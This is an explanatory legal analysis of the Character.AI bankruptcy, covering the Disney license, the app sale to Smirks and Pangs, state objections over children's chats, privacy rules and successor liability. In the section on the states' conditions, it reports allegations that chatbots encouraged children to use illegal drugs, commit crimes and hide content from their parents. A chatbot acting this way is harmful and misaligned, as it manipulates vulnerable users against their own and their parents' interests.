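A liquidating plan gives creditors the most influence because they can vote on it. A class of creditors accepts a plan if more than half of those voting support it and their claims make up at least two thirds of the dollar amount voted. The plan could put families in their own class, set rules for valuing their claims, and require the administrator to cooperate with claims on the company's insurance. It could also create a trust to pursue lawsuits and pay families over several years. But a plan must normally pay administrative costs in full. If the sale money could not cover them, the judge could approve a plan only if the creditors owed those costs agreed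 to accept less.

Chapter 7 caps the trustee's fee at a percentage of the money the trustee pays out. On $25 million, the maximum would be about $773,000, which would lower the dividend in the middle row of the example by roughly one percentage point. The trustee's lawyers would add to the cost. In return, the families would have someone independent of management review the company's payments and agreements, including those with Disney.

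A structured dismissal ends the bankruptcy case but adds terms about who receives the remaining money. The Supreme Court limited these arrangements in *Czyzewski v. Jevic Holding Corp.* (2017). Jevic, a trucking company, had laid off its drivers without the required notice, which left them with $8.3 million in priority wage claims. A settlement skipped the drivers and paid lower-ranking general unsecured creditors. Judge Shannon, who also presides over the Character Technologies case, approved the arrangement in 2012. The Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy court could not approve the arrangement without the drivers' consent.

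*Jevic* prevents a dismissal from paying shareholders ahead of families without the families' consent. The same rule can also work against families, because they rank below employees with priority wage claims and the bankruptcy lawyers. If there were not enough money to pay those creditors in full, the company could not use a dismissal to set money aside for injured children unless those creditors agreed.

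An ordinary dismissal would be worse for most families because it would leave them to sue and collect under state law, and those who obtained judgments first could take whatever the company still had. The California family's case had barely started in October, and families who have not sued would be even further behind.

None of these endings would give Character Technologies a discharge. Under section 727(a)(1), only an individual can receive one in Chapter 7. Section 1141(d)(3) also denies a discharge to a corporation that sells substantially all its property and stops doing business under a Chapter 11 plan. An empty corporation, unlike a person, doesn't need relief from old debts to start again. Congress also wanted to discourage people from buying the shells of failed companies for other uses.

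The families' unpaid claims would therefore survive. This matters mainly if someone finds property that the estate missed, or if a family needs to sue the company to reach its insurance. A family that missed the bar date might still be able to bring such a suit, because the insurer's money would not reduce what the other creditors receive. The family would first have to check whether a liquidating plan contained an injunction against it.

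## The asset sale and the conditions the states sought

Most of the money for Character Technologies' creditors will come from two sales. Disney is buying a license to some of the company's technology, and Smirks and Pangs Acquisition is buying the app. State attorneys general objected to both sales, mainly because of what might happen to children's conversations. Judge Shannon had not ruled on the sales as of 6 December 2026, the day before the hearing.

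### Disney's license

Disney's deal began before the bankruptcy, with a services agreement that it and Character Technologies signed on 18 September. That agreement included an "Exclusivity and Prepayment Agreement", according to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*. Its name suggests that Disney paid some money in advance and that Character Technologies accepted limits on dealing with other companies. Disney also took on most of the staff, so any rival bidder would be buying the business without most of its employees.

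Disney's license is perpetual but non-exclusive. The two sales are compatible because Character Technologies can license the technology to Disney and still sell it to someone else. If the legal claims Disney is also buying include any against Disney itself, nobody will have a reason to bring them after the sale.

Disney did not bid for the app or its users. Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026) reports that the US Trustee told the court Disney's deal did "not appear to include" personal information. The privacy dispute therefore concerned the company's other assets.

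### The dispute over the bidding rules

On 13 October, Character Technologies proposed rules that would require any rival bidder for the assets Disney wanted to offer at least $21.7 million. That minimum covered Disney's price, its $700,000 break-up fee and another $1 million. On 23 October, 31 states and the District of Columbia objected. Others joined over the following week, and Rijo counts 40 states. The US Trustee objected separately and argued that the court could not approve any sale of customer data without first appointing a privacy ombudsman.

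On 30 October Judge Shannon indicated that he would overrule the objections, and he signed the order on 4 November. The revised timetable gave the states about another week by moving the auction from 23 November to 1 December. Most states accepted the revised order's wording, but Florida still objected. The order ended the argument over the bidding process, but the states could still oppose the sales themselves.

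Published accounts do not describe what A.D., the child who took part in the case through a guardian, asked for in her statement on the rules. Rijo lists the filing separately from the formal objections, so she may have raised a concern without opposing the sale. There is no evidence that her statement led the company to drop the paragraph treating silence as consent.

### The buyer of the app

On 14 November, Character Technologies chose Smirks and Pangs, a company registered in Delaware the day before, as the opening bidder for the platform. Smirks and Pangs offered $10 million in cash and agreed to assume some liabilities (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). It would have received $350,000 if another bidder had won.

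Character Technologies asked the court to let it keep the bidder's financial backer secret, arguing that publicity could expose the backer's investment strategy and make it harder for the new business to compete. The judge approved Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder only if the company identified the backer, according to Harrison Dupré. The company then named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, reports that Octave Fund I, a venture fund the firm manages, owns all of Smirks and Pangs.

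The states also questioned the buyer's independence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). They said the buyer had to hire only one employee, Character Technologies' top lawyer, although the company had told the court that the two businesses had no ties. Buyers often keep some of a seller's managers, so the job does not prove a conflict of interest, but the judge has to consider it. In *In re Abbotts Dairies* (1986), the buyer of a bankrupt dairy had offered the seller's chief executive a well-paid job. The Third Circuit held that a bankruptcy court, when it approves a sale, must decide whether the buyer acted in good faith.

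The auction more than doubled the cash price. The table compares the two winning bids.

| Term | Disney | Smirks and Pangs |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | License to certain technology; certain legal claims | Brand, website, apps, AI models and adult users' accounts |
| Opening bid | $20 million | $10 million in cash, plus assumed liabilities |
| Winning bid | $20 million | $24.7 million in cash; over $32 million in all |
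| Break-up fee if it lost | $700,000 | $350,000 |
| Backup bidder | None announced | Immersive Holdings |

Immersive Holdings can buy the platform if Smirks and Pangs does not complete the purchase. The company has not announced Immersive's price or said how it would handle users' data.

### The nine conditions

The states had set out what they wanted from any buyer in their notice of 14 October, a month before they knew who the buyer would be. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026) summarizes some of the allegations behind the notice, including that chatbots had encouraged children to use illegal drugs, commit crimes and hide content from their parents. According to Bot Mutiny, the states asked for:

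- age checks that do not rely only on the birth date a user enters
- limits on minors' open-ended chats
- removal of characters that claim to be therapists, doctors or lawyers
- safeguards for users in crisis
- a privacy program
- advertising opt-outs that work across a user's devices
- no training of AI models on chats beyond what users and parents had validly agreed to
- a chance for all users to delete their data before a sale
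- an end to misleading claims about safety and about whether characters are human.

Most of these conditions concern how the new owner would run the app, and a state could still try to impose them later through its own laws. Timing matters more for the conditions on deletion and training, because once the buyer has the chats, it could copy them or train a model on them before any state had time to sue.

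The states also argued that removing names would not make the chats anonymous. A user might mention a school, an employer or a neighborhood over months of conversation, and together these details could identify the user.

The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November did not meet the states' conditions. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, explains that Character Technologies gave the buyer new assurances about users' consent, age checks and dealings with state attorneys general, but these expired when the sale closed. The buyer made no commitments about privacy or safety after that date. It would not have to honor users' requests to delete their data, according to Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*.

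The contract was also conditional on a court order that allowed the transfer of the chats "without requiring any further consent of any third parties", protected the buyer from claims over earlier chats, and imposed no obligations that the buyer had not accepted. The judge can still set conditions. Smirks and Pangs could then refuse to complete the purchase, but that threat is weaker now that there is a backup bidder.

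### The privacy policy

Congress restricted sales of customer data in bankruptcy after the failure of Toysmart, an online toy store, in 2000. Toysmart had promised never to share its customers' information, then tried to sell its customer list. The Federal Trade Commission sued, and later agreed that Toysmart could sell the list to a buyer that took over the whole website and followed the same privacy policy. A Disney subsidiary eventually paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed.

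The resulting rule, in section 363(b)(1) of the Bankruptcy Code, applies if, on the day a company filed for bankruptcy, its privacy policy prohibited transferring personal information to unrelated companies. The company can then sell the information only if the sale is consistent with the policy, or if the court approves the sale after a consumer privacy ombudsman is appointed. The court cannot approve the sale if someone shows that it would break another law.

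Character Technologies argued that its policy permitted the sale and that the law therefore did not require an ombudsman. The version dated 1 July 2026 said the company "may disclose certain information" in connection with a sale of company assets. The US Trustee called this ambiguous because it mentioned disclosing information but not selling or transferring it. The states cited another sentence in the policy, "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration".

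The company has the better argument on the first passage, since a buyer of the whole platform could hardly run it without users' information. But the passage is hard to reconcile with the promise not to sell, which is more specific and which users could reasonably have relied on. Some characters also promised testers privacy. A court is unlikely to treat those promises as company policy, but a state could use them as evidence that the app deceived users.

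The US Trustee said that the company had updated its privacy policy while apparently trying to sell its assets, and asked the company to explain earlier versions and how it had told users about changes. Section 363(b)(1) applies to the policy in force when the company filed for bankruptcy, so a stricter version from 2024 might not trigger the rule. But a child who stopped using the app in 2024 may never have seen the new wording, and a state could argue under its consumer-protection law that the company still had to keep the earlier promise.

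### The privacy ombudsman

At the hearing on 30 October, Judge Shannon encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, according to a report by the news service MLex, cited in *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The company had already said it might agree to one. On 18 November the US Trustee appointed Lucy L. Thomson as ombudsman, Jones notes.

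Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that North Carolina's attorney general later said the court had ordered the ombudsman's appointment. The two accounts are consistent, because under section 332 of the Bankruptcy Code the court orders an appointment and the US Trustee selects the person. The attorney general also said that the ombudsman would report to the court before any assets were sold.

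An ombudsman can advise the judge on the privacy policy, the risks to users and ways to reduce them, but cannot block a sale. Thomson had 19 days between her appointment and the sale hearing to examine data from more than 21 million US accounts and the models trained on users' chats. No published source had described her conclusions by 6 December.

The 23andMe bankruptcy is the closest recent comparison. The states wanted the company to get each customer's express consent before selling genetic data, which the company called impractical with 13 million customers. The court approved the sale in 2025, according to ABI. Judge Shannon may be equally reluctant to require new consent from every Character.AI user. But 23andMe's buyer had accepted safeguards that satisfied several states, while Smirks and Pangs had accepted none in its November contract.

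### The objection of 20 November

The states objected to the platform sale on 20 November. Their coalition then had 42 attorneys general, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). They asked the judge to reject Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder and deny its break-up fee. At a minimum, they wanted children's chats and other sensitive data left out of any sale.

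The states argued that their own laws prohibited the company from selling users' personal information, particularly chats that users had created as minors. They also cited federal law, which requires verified parental permission before a company shares personal information about children under 13. If section 363(b)(1) applies and the states show that selling this information would break the law, the judge cannot approve that part of the sale.

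The states also said the platform could not be transferred without the safeguards that consumer and chatbot laws require. According to Bot Mutiny, the California announcement lists chatbot safety laws in California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut that take effect on 1 January 2027. The company expects to close the sale around 31 December, so the new owner would have to comply with those laws almost immediately, whatever the sale order required.

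#### Models trained on children's chats

Excluding the chats from the sale would not remove what an AI model had already learned from them. Character Technologies says in its training documentation that it trains models on users' interactions, and a model can sometimes reproduce personal information from its training data. The states therefore also asked the judge to exclude models trained on the sensitive data, according to Jones.

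They cited earlier Federal Trade Commission orders, including one that made the photo app Everalbum delete models and algorithms it had developed from biometric information. These orders show that a regulator can require a company to destroy a model, but they do not require a bankruptcy judge to exclude a model from a sale.

Excluding the models would probably lower the price, because they are part of what Smirks and Pangs agreed to buy. Families with injury claims could then receive less money, even if they wanted the models destroyed. The buyer might be able to replace some of the models with publicly available ones, but users would probably notice the difference.

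The judge may not have to treat all the models alike. According to the states, Character Technologies told its proposed buyer that it kept records of where each model's training data came from and which consents covered it. If the records are accurate, the ombudsman could use them to identify models trained on children's chats. Jones points out that it is still unknown whether the company used the chats of Sewell Setzer III, Megan Garcia's son, to train any of the models.

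### The company's promise to leave out minors' accounts

Character Technologies changed, or at least clarified, its position on children's data after the auction. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, it promised that Smirks and Pangs would not receive the accounts of users under 18 or any associated data. It also rejected the description of the deal as "a sale of user data to a data buyer". Adult users' information would transfer so they could keep their characters and chat histories.

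That distinction is somewhat persuasive, because a business that needs chats to run an app has different reasons for wanting them than a company that plans to resell them. Regulators would have accepted some buyers for Toysmart's list for the same reason. But Toysmart's buyer would have had to follow the old privacy policy, and Smirks and Pangs had made no such promise in the November contract. The company now says the buyer is "committed" to high safety and privacy standards. Users could enforce that statement much more easily if the judge included it in the sale order.

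The promise also depends on the company knowing which accounts belong to minors. In October the states told the court that the app had lacked adequate age verification from 2022 through 2025, so the company had probably recorded many children as adults. The states cited company records showing more than 21.6 million US accounts created by March 2025, including 2.1 million with a declared age under 18. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many of the other 19.5 million belong to children, but if 5 percent did, for example, nearly a million children's accounts would still go to the buyer.

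Later age checks might miss these accounts. A child who gave a false birth date in 2023 and stopped using the app in 2024 probably never had an age check. Such children could include those whose parents took the app away after an injury.

Some users who wrote chats as minors are also now adults. A user who was 15 in early 2023 would have turned 18 by the end of 2026, so an exclusion that covers only the accounts of current minors would let that user's childhood conversations transfer. The states' objection is broader and covers chats that users created as minors. It is unclear which approach the final contract takes.

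### Keeping the chats as evidence

A family suing over an injury may need the same chats that the states want to keep from the buyer, because those chats can show what a character told a child and how the conversations changed over time. The states say the company also gave risk scores to accounts it had flagged. If it gave a child's account a high score and did nothing, the family could use the score to argue that the company knew about the danger.

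A child's account left out of the sale would stay with Character Technologies rather than being deleted. But the company has announced no plan for storing it, and the buyer is taking over the server contracts. Someone would have to copy the excluded chats before the systems changed hands and then pay to keep them secure. A later trustee with little money might ask the judge for permission to destroy them.

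The way a family could seek the records would depend on where they ended up.

| Child's account | Likely holder of the chats | How the family could seek them |
|---|---|---|
| Registered as under 18 | Character Technologies | A request in the bankruptcy case |
| Registered as an adult | Smirks and Pangs | A subpoena in the family's lawsuit |
| Deleted before the sale | Possibly nobody | Copies on the child's devices or in a backup |

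Bankruptcy Rule 2004 lets a creditor ask the court to order a debtor or others to produce documents about the debtor's conduct and debts. A family with an injury claim could use this rule even if it had not filed a lawsuit. A family that was already suing might have more difficulty, because many judges do not let creditors use Rule 2004 to avoid the limits on gathering evidence in an existing case.

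The sale could also split some of the evidence between two companies. If Character Technologies kept a child's chats while the buyer took the characters and the models, an expert might need records from both to work out why a character had responded as it did.

The law already requires companies to preserve evidence when they expect a lawsuit. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), a judge can impose penalties on a party that loses electronic evidence because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep it. If the party destroyed the evidence to keep it from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to assume the evidence was unfavorable to that party.

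These penalties would do little to deter a company with no business left. They normally wouldn't apply to Google or the founders if Character Technologies lost the records without their involvement. Losing the records could therefore hurt a family most in its case against Google and the founders, who can still pay.

The states want every user to have a chance to delete their data before the sale, and many parents would understandably want to do so. But a family that deleted an account could destroy the best evidence for its own claim, and a judge could penalize the family if it had already been planning to sue. It would be safer for the family to get a copy first and ask the company in writing to preserve the original.

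The court could protect privacy and evidence by ordering an independent custodian to keep a locked copy of the chats. The buyer would have no access, nobody could train a model on the copy, and families could ask a judge for the records they needed. The custodian could keep copies of the relevant models on the same terms. No published account of the sale mentions such an arrangement, or any duty on the buyer to preserve chats for lawsuits.

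Families may still be able to ask for one at the sale hearing. The general deadline for objections was 18 November, but the sale notice allows later objections to changes in an opening bidder's contract. If the parties excluded minors' accounts after that date, a family could argue that this was such a change and that the order should specify what will happen to the excluded records.

### What the judge can decide in December

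Judge Shannon can approve the Disney license and the platform sale together, or approve one and delay the other. Disney's deal is easier to separate from the dispute over chats because it apparently includes no user data. But the states have objected to it too, and the judge must still consider the releases Disney would receive.

For the platform, he could require the new owner to accept some of the nine conditions, exclude particular data or models, or postpone the decision until the ombudsman has done more work. Keeping the app running during a delay would cost the company money. If neither bidder accepted the court's terms, the company might have to shut the platform down, as it warned users in October. Character Technologies would still hold all the chats, including adults' chats, and would need a plan to protect or delete them.

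An objector that loses at the hearing normally has 14 days to appeal. If the judge signed an order on 8 December, the deadline would be 22 December, nine days before the expected closing. The objector would also need to ask a court to pause the sale, because under section 363(m) a successful appeal generally cannot undo a completed sale to a good-faith buyer. Without a pause, the new owner would already have the adult users' chats by the time an appeal succeeded.

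## Whether the buyers can be sued for earlier harm

If Judge Shannon approves the sales, Smirks and Pangs will have the app, and Character Technologies will have cash and old debts. A family harmed before the sale would rather sue the company that now runs the app, but that suit will probably fail. A bankruptcy judge can cut off most claims against a buyer for what the seller did, and under Third Circuit precedent the bankruptcy estate may own any claims that survive. A child injured by the app after the sale is in a much better position, because the child can sue the new owner over its own conduct.

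### When a buyer is liable outside bankruptcy

A company that buys another company's assets does not normally take on the seller's debts. Successor liability is a group of exceptions to that rule. Without them, the owners of a business could escape an injury claim by selling everything to a new company with the same name and closing the old one.

The exceptions vary by state. The table applies the five main ones to the two buyers, leaving aside the bankruptcy.

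| Exception | What a family must show | Smirks and Pangs | Disney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The buyer agreed to take on the debt | Took on some debts, but apparently no injury claims | No sign of an agreement |
| Merger in fact | The two companies combined in all but name, usually with the seller's shareholders receiving shares in the buyer | Unlikely, because it is paying mostly cash | Unlikely, because it is paying cash |
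| Mere continuation | The buyer is the old company in a new form, usually with the same owners and managers | Unlikely unless shared owners come to light | Unlikely, although it hired most of the staff |
| Fraud | The parties made the sale to keep assets from creditors | Hard to show after a public auction | Hard to show, although the states question its September agreements |
| Product line | The buyer continues to make the same product and benefits from the seller's reputation | The family's best argument | Weak, because Disney will not run the app |

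The product-line exception comes from a California case, *Ray v. Alad* (1977). A man fell from a defective ladder after its maker had sold its business and dissolved. The buyer was making the same ladders under the same name, and the California Supreme Court held it strictly liable for the ladder its predecessor had made. The court gave three reasons: the sale had left the man with nobody else to sue, the buyer could spread the cost of injuries across its customers, and a company that profits from a brand's reputation should also take responsibility for the brand's defective products.

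Smirks and Pangs fits much of that description. It is buying the brand, the website and the apps. *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it is also buying all the AI models and their weights, the trained numbers that determine how a model responds. Users will find the same characters in the same app.

But most states have not adopted the exception. Florida, New York and Texas, where three of the settled families sued, reject it. The exception also covers only strict liability, so a family would first have to persuade a court that a chatbot is a product. Even California limits it when the seller was bankrupt. In *Stewart v. Telex Communications* (1991), a California appeals court refused to apply it to a company that had bought a bankrupt antenna maker's business, because the bankruptcy, not the purchase, had destroyed the injured person's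 remedy. Smirks and Pangs could make the same argument.

### How a free and clear sale cuts off the claims

Section 363(f) of the Bankruptcy Code lets a debtor sell property free of "any interest in such property" if the sale meets one of five conditions. One is that the holder of the interest consents, and another is that a court could make the holder accept money in place of the interest. Congress clearly meant "interest" to cover mortgages and similar rights, but whether a child's injury claim counts as an interest in an app is less clear.

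The Third Circuit read the phrase "interest in such property" broadly in *In re Trans World Airlines* (2003). American Airlines had bought the bankrupt airline's assets in 2001. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission wanted to pursue American over discrimination complaints against TWA, and a group of flight attendants wanted American to honor travel vouchers they had won in an earlier settlement. The court accepted that neither group had a right to any particular plane or route. It held that their claims were still interests in the property because they arose from it, since TWA would not have employed these people if it had not run an airline.

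The court also relied on the order in which creditors are paid in bankruptcy. The claims against TWA were unsecured. If the claimants could collect in full from American, they would recover more than TWA's other unsecured creditors, and a buyer that expected to pay them would offer less for the assets. All the claims could be turned into money, so the sale met the condition about accepting payment.

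A family probably wouldn't gain much by arguing that *Trans World Airlines* involved employees, not people injured by a product. A chatbot's design is at least as closely connected to a child's injury as an airline's routes are to how it treats its staff.

The company may be unable to treat a family's silence as consent to a sale free of its claims, but it can rely on the condition that the family could be compelled to accept money for those claims, as the buyer did in *Trans World Airlines*.

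Buyers usually insist on protection from claims over earlier harm. Bondoro's *Francesca's Acquisition*, a summary of a clothing retailer's bankruptcy sale, includes a typical finding that the buyer would not have bought the assets unless they came free of encumbrances. The threat of litigation had driven away buyers for Character.AI before the bankruptcy, so the protection probably raised the price. All unsecured creditors, such as a cloud-computing supplier, share that higher price, but only injured families give up a product-line claim in exchange.

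### Families without proper notice

A court order cannot normally end the rights of someone who had no fair chance to object. General Motors' bankruptcy is the best-known example. In 2009, 40 days after filing, the old company sold its business free and clear to a new company. Some of the old company's cars had an ignition switch that could turn off while the car was moving, which disabled the airbags. The old company mailed notice of the sale to people who had already sued, but notified most other owners only through newspaper advertisements. The new company began recalling the cars in 2014.

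In *In re Motors Liquidation* (2016), the federal appeals court in New York held that the sale order did not protect the new General Motors from car owners' claims over a defective ignition switch, because the owners had not received the direct notice they were owed. The old company owed them that notice because it knew or should have known about the defect and had their addresses, which federal law required it to keep for recalls. The new company argued that the owners' objections would have changed nothing, but the court was not persuaded, because everyone involved wanted a quick sale and might have made concessions to get one.

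Character Technologies could face a similar argument about children whose accounts it had given high risk scores. *Character.ai rewrites Disney sale notice after 39 states and DC object* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the states asked the company to send injury claimants a plain-language notice and to post one on the platform. They complained that the original notice didn't mention that the proposed Disney order would bar successor liability.

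The company rewrote the notice and published it on its blog on 5 November, 13 days before objections were due. But the blog post, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, is a formal court document that few parents would find or understand. It is unclear whether the company also emailed it to users or sent it to every family that had complained.

Families had even less time to read the platform contract. Rijo reports that the company filed the signed version on 16 November, two days before the deadline to object to Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder.

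The comparison with General Motors has two weaknesses. First, nobody told the judge about the ignition switch before that sale, whereas dozens of states have told Judge Shannon about harm to children. Smirks and Pangs could therefore argue that one more family's objection would have made no difference. Second, the New York court's decision doesn't bind Judge Shannon, although the Third Circuit applies the same basic distinction between creditors a company knows about and those it doesn't.

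### People hurt after the sale

Some people cannot receive notice of a bankruptcy sale because nobody could know who they are. In *In re Grumman Olson Industries* (2012), Grumman had built a delivery truck in 1994 and sold its business in bankruptcy in 2003. In 2008, the truck hit a pole while a woman was driving it. A federal district court in New York held that the sale order did not prevent her from suing the buyer as Grumman's successor. At the time of the sale, she had not been injured and had no dealings with Grumman, so she could not object to the sale or share in the proceeds.

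The Third Circuit would ask when her claim arose. Under its test in *Grossman's*, the date of exposure determines whether someone has a claim in the bankruptcy, so a person can have one before becoming ill. A judge must still decide separately whether it is fair to bind that person. In *Grossman's*, the court did not decide whether the bankruptcy had ended a woman's asbestos claim. It sent the case back for a judge to consider, among other things, what she could have known when the company gave notice.

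This test is awkward to apply to a chatbot because a child may talk to a character every day for two years, whereas a person may inhale asbestos once and fall ill 30 years later. If the child first used the app in 2025 and a conversation in 2027 caused an injury, the later conversation should count as the relevant exposure. If the injury was a dependency that grew throughout those years, part of the claim probably arose before the bankruptcy.

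Companies sometimes ask the court to appoint a representative to negotiate for a share of the money on behalf of future victims. No published account mentions a representative in this case. Without one, Smirks and Pangs will find it harder to argue that the order binds people who had never used the app before the judge signed it.

### Who owns a claim against a successor

Even if the sale order doesn't bar a family's suit, the claim may belong to the bankruptcy estate rather than the family. In *In re Emoral* (2014), a manufacturer of diacetyl, a chemical used in butter flavoring, sold its business to a company called Aaroma and later went bankrupt. People who said the chemical had damaged their health sued Aaroma, arguing that it was a mere continuation of the manufacturer. The bankruptcy trustee had already settled with Aaroma for $500,000 and released all the claims the estate owned.

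The Third Circuit held, over one judge's dissent, that the release covered the injured people's successor claims. Their injuries differed, but they all argued that Aaroma was responsible because it had continued the old business. Any creditor of the manufacturer could have made that argument, so the court treated the claim as common property, which the trustee could settle for all the creditors.

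The court went further in *In re Whittaker Clark & Daniels* (2025). Whittaker, a talc supplier, had sold its business to the chemical distributor Brenntag in 2004 and filed for bankruptcy in 2023 while facing claims that its talc had caused cancer. The Third Circuit held that the estate owned the claims against Brenntag as Whittaker's successor. It focused on the facts that would make Brenntag responsible, not on each person's illness.

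The families' best response is that only people injured by a product can use the product-line exception, so a claim based on it cannot belong to creditors in general. That argument is weak under *Whittaker* because the facts about the buyer's continuing business would still be the same for every injured person.

Both cases involved sales made before the bankruptcy, as did Disney's September agreements. The sale to Smirks and Pangs will come after the petition, so the estate did not own a successor claim against that buyer on 12 October. But the estate can acquire property during the case, and a court might well extend the rule. Either way, the sale order would make the question unimportant for most families.

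Whether the estate or the family owns the successor claim can greatly affect how much the family receives. Suppose the estate settles the claim for $5 million and owes unsecured creditors $75 million. A family with a $5 million claim against the estate would receive about $333,000 from the settlement. If the family could sue the buyer directly and won, it could collect the full $5 million. If the estate owns the successor claim, the family cannot avoid the smaller payment by suing first, because the automatic stay protects claims that belong to the estate.

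The rule doesn't cover a claim that a buyer itself injured someone. That claim belongs to the injured person, so the estate can't release it.

### The platform contract

Smirks and Pangs agreed in November to take on "certain specified liabilities", including overdue bills on the contracts it wanted to keep, according to Rijo. It is unclear what else is on the list. The list almost certainly excludes injury claims, because the signed contract required a court finding that the buyer had no liability for "any user interactions" before the closing.

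That phrase could cover a wide range of claims, including negligence, product liability, deception and misuse of a child's data. It has no starting date, and it runs until the sale closes rather than ending on the date of the bankruptcy petition. Since the company expects to close the sale about three weeks after the hearing, the finding would cover conversations that take place after the judge makes it.

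Judge Shannon could sign a more narrowly worded order that limits the finding to claims that arose before the hearing, or excludes anyone who was entitled to direct notice and did not receive it. The buyer could argue that it bid relying on the November terms. But those terms may have changed, since both sides reserved the right to amend the contract and the auction more than doubled the cash price.

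The buyer also knew it was taking on a business under investigation. The company's standard contract offered bidders the assets "as is", and Rijo reports that under it an attorney general's investigation did not count as a material adverse effect, a serious problem that can let a buyer back out. If the signed contract kept that term, Smirks and Pangs cannot refuse to close just because a state opens a new case.

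### Disney's license and releases

Disney is much less likely than Smirks and Pangs to count as a successor, because it is not taking over the app, the brand or the users. Hiring a company's staff does not normally make the new employer liable for what the old one did.

The scale of the hiring is unusual, however. According to *Disney Budgets $180M For Staff From Bankrupt Character.AI* (Lang, 2026), Disney budgeted $180 million for Character.AI's employees, nine times what it is paying for the license and other assets. Creditors share only the payment for the license and other assets. Rijo reports that Disney acquired the right to recruit the staff in agreements it signed on 18 September, 24 days before the bankruptcy petition.

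The estate could investigate whether the company gave up too much in those agreements. Under section 548 of the Bankruptcy Code, it can recover property that a debtor transferred in the two years before its bankruptcy petition if the debtor was insolvent and did not receive reasonably equivalent value. The estate would face real obstacles because employees are generally free to change jobs and Disney paid the company money it badly needed.

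The proposed Disney order could end any such investigation. Under the order, Character Technologies would release Disney and the former employees Disney hired from claims going back to "the beginning of time", as Rijo reports. The release would run until the closing or the date of the order, whichever came later. According to the sale notice, the order would also approve the license and the September agreements as "a single, interrelated, and integrated transaction". The September agreements could then receive much of the same protection as the court-approved sale.

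After *Emoral*, the release could also affect the families. If the estate owns any claim that Disney is Character Technologies' successor, the company can give up that claim without the families' agreement. Selling Disney "certain Company claims" could have the same effect. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* does not describe those claims or price them separately, so creditors cannot tell from the announcement what the estate is receiving for them.

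Judge Shannon has to consider that before approving the release. Under *In re Martin* (1996), a Third Circuit decision about settlements, he would weigh the claims' chance of success, the difficulty of collecting, the cost and complexity of the litigation, and the interests of creditors. The successor claim against Disney looks weak and worth very little, but the claims about the September agreements could be worth more.

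Character Technologies cannot use its own release to give up a family's separate claim against an individual employee. But the states say the proposed order also contains an injunction against claims by litigants and government authorities. Depending on its wording, the injunction could stop a family from suing a former engineer over the engineer's own work. The family could ask the judge to limit the injunction to claims that Disney is liable because it bought or licensed the company's assets.

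### Four children

The table shows how these rules would apply to four invented cases, assuming that the judge approves the platform sale with the protections in the November contract and that the sale closes on 31 December 2026.

| Child | Can the family sue Smirks and Pangs? | Claim against Character Technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Injured in 2024; family has sued | Almost certainly not | General unsecured claim |
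| Injured in 2025; family did not know the app was involved | Only if it lacked proper notice, and probably not even then | General unsecured claim, perhaps filed late |
| Injured in November 2026, while the debtor ran the app | Probably not | Possible administrative claim, paid ahead of older injuries |
| Injured in 2027 by a model the new owner bought | Yes, over the new owner's conduct | Probably none |

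A family that has already sued is the easiest case, because the company knows who they are and can send notice directly to their lawyer. Once the family has had notice and a chance to object, *Trans World Airlines* applies fully. Their effort is then better spent on their proof of claim, any insurance, and their case against Google and the founders.

The family that learns the cause later has more arguments. Suppose the company had flagged the child's account as high risk in 2025 but sent no notice of the sale. The family could rely on *Motors Liquidation* to argue that the sale order did not bind it. It would still need a state that accepts the product-line exception, and would have to persuade the court that *Emoral* and *Whittaker* don't apply. It might win one of these arguments but is unlikely to win all three. Asking Judge Shannon to accept a late claim would cost much less than suing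 the buyers.

The estate is a better source of payment for the child injured in November 2026 than for the other two. The buyer's contract is written to cut off claims from that month too, but notice of the sale was weak. A child injured on 20 November, for example, had not yet been hurt when sale objections were due on 18 November. A child who first uses the app between the hearing and the closing has no connection with the company when the judge signs the order, much like the driver in *Grumman Olson*. A court might refuse to apply the order to that child, but the family would still have to establish successor liability under state law.

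The family of the child injured in 2027 doesn't need successor liability to sue Smirks and Pangs. Grumman had finished building its truck long before the buyer took over, but a chatbot produces each reply when a user sends a message, on computers the operator runs or rents and with safeguards the operator chooses. If Smirks and Pangs offers a dangerous chatbot in 2027, the family can argue that the company itself was negligent or supplied a defective product, whoever trained the model.

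The new owner would struggle to claim it hadn't been warned, because the lawsuits and the states' objections describe the alleged dangers in detail. A company that knows about a risk has more reason to guard against it. The promise to leave minors' accounts out of the sale also wouldn't help it much if a child who was harmed had registered as an adult or joined after the sale.

The case is harder if a user became dependent on the app before the sale and remained so afterward. Smirks and Pangs could use the "user interactions" finding to limit its responsibility to what happened after the closing. Experts would then have to separate the harm done before the closing from the harm done after it. The family could also argue that the buyer had its own duty to warn existing users. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* recognizes such a duty for some successors that have a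 continuing relationship with the seller's customers and know, or should know, about a danger. Because this claim would concern the buyer's own failure to warn, *Motors Liquidation* supports treating it as outside the sale order.

### What a state can demand of the new owner

States also lose some rights in a free and clear sale. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a government agency, could not pursue American Airlines over TWA's past conduct, so Kentucky probably cannot collect penalties from Smirks and Pangs for what Character Technologies did in 2024.

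A state can still sue the new owner over what it does after the closing. For example, the Kentucky Attorney General alleges that the limit on open-ended chats applied only to users who said they were under 18. If Smirks and Pangs kept an inadequate age check, Kentucky could use its earlier complaint to show that the problem was well known.

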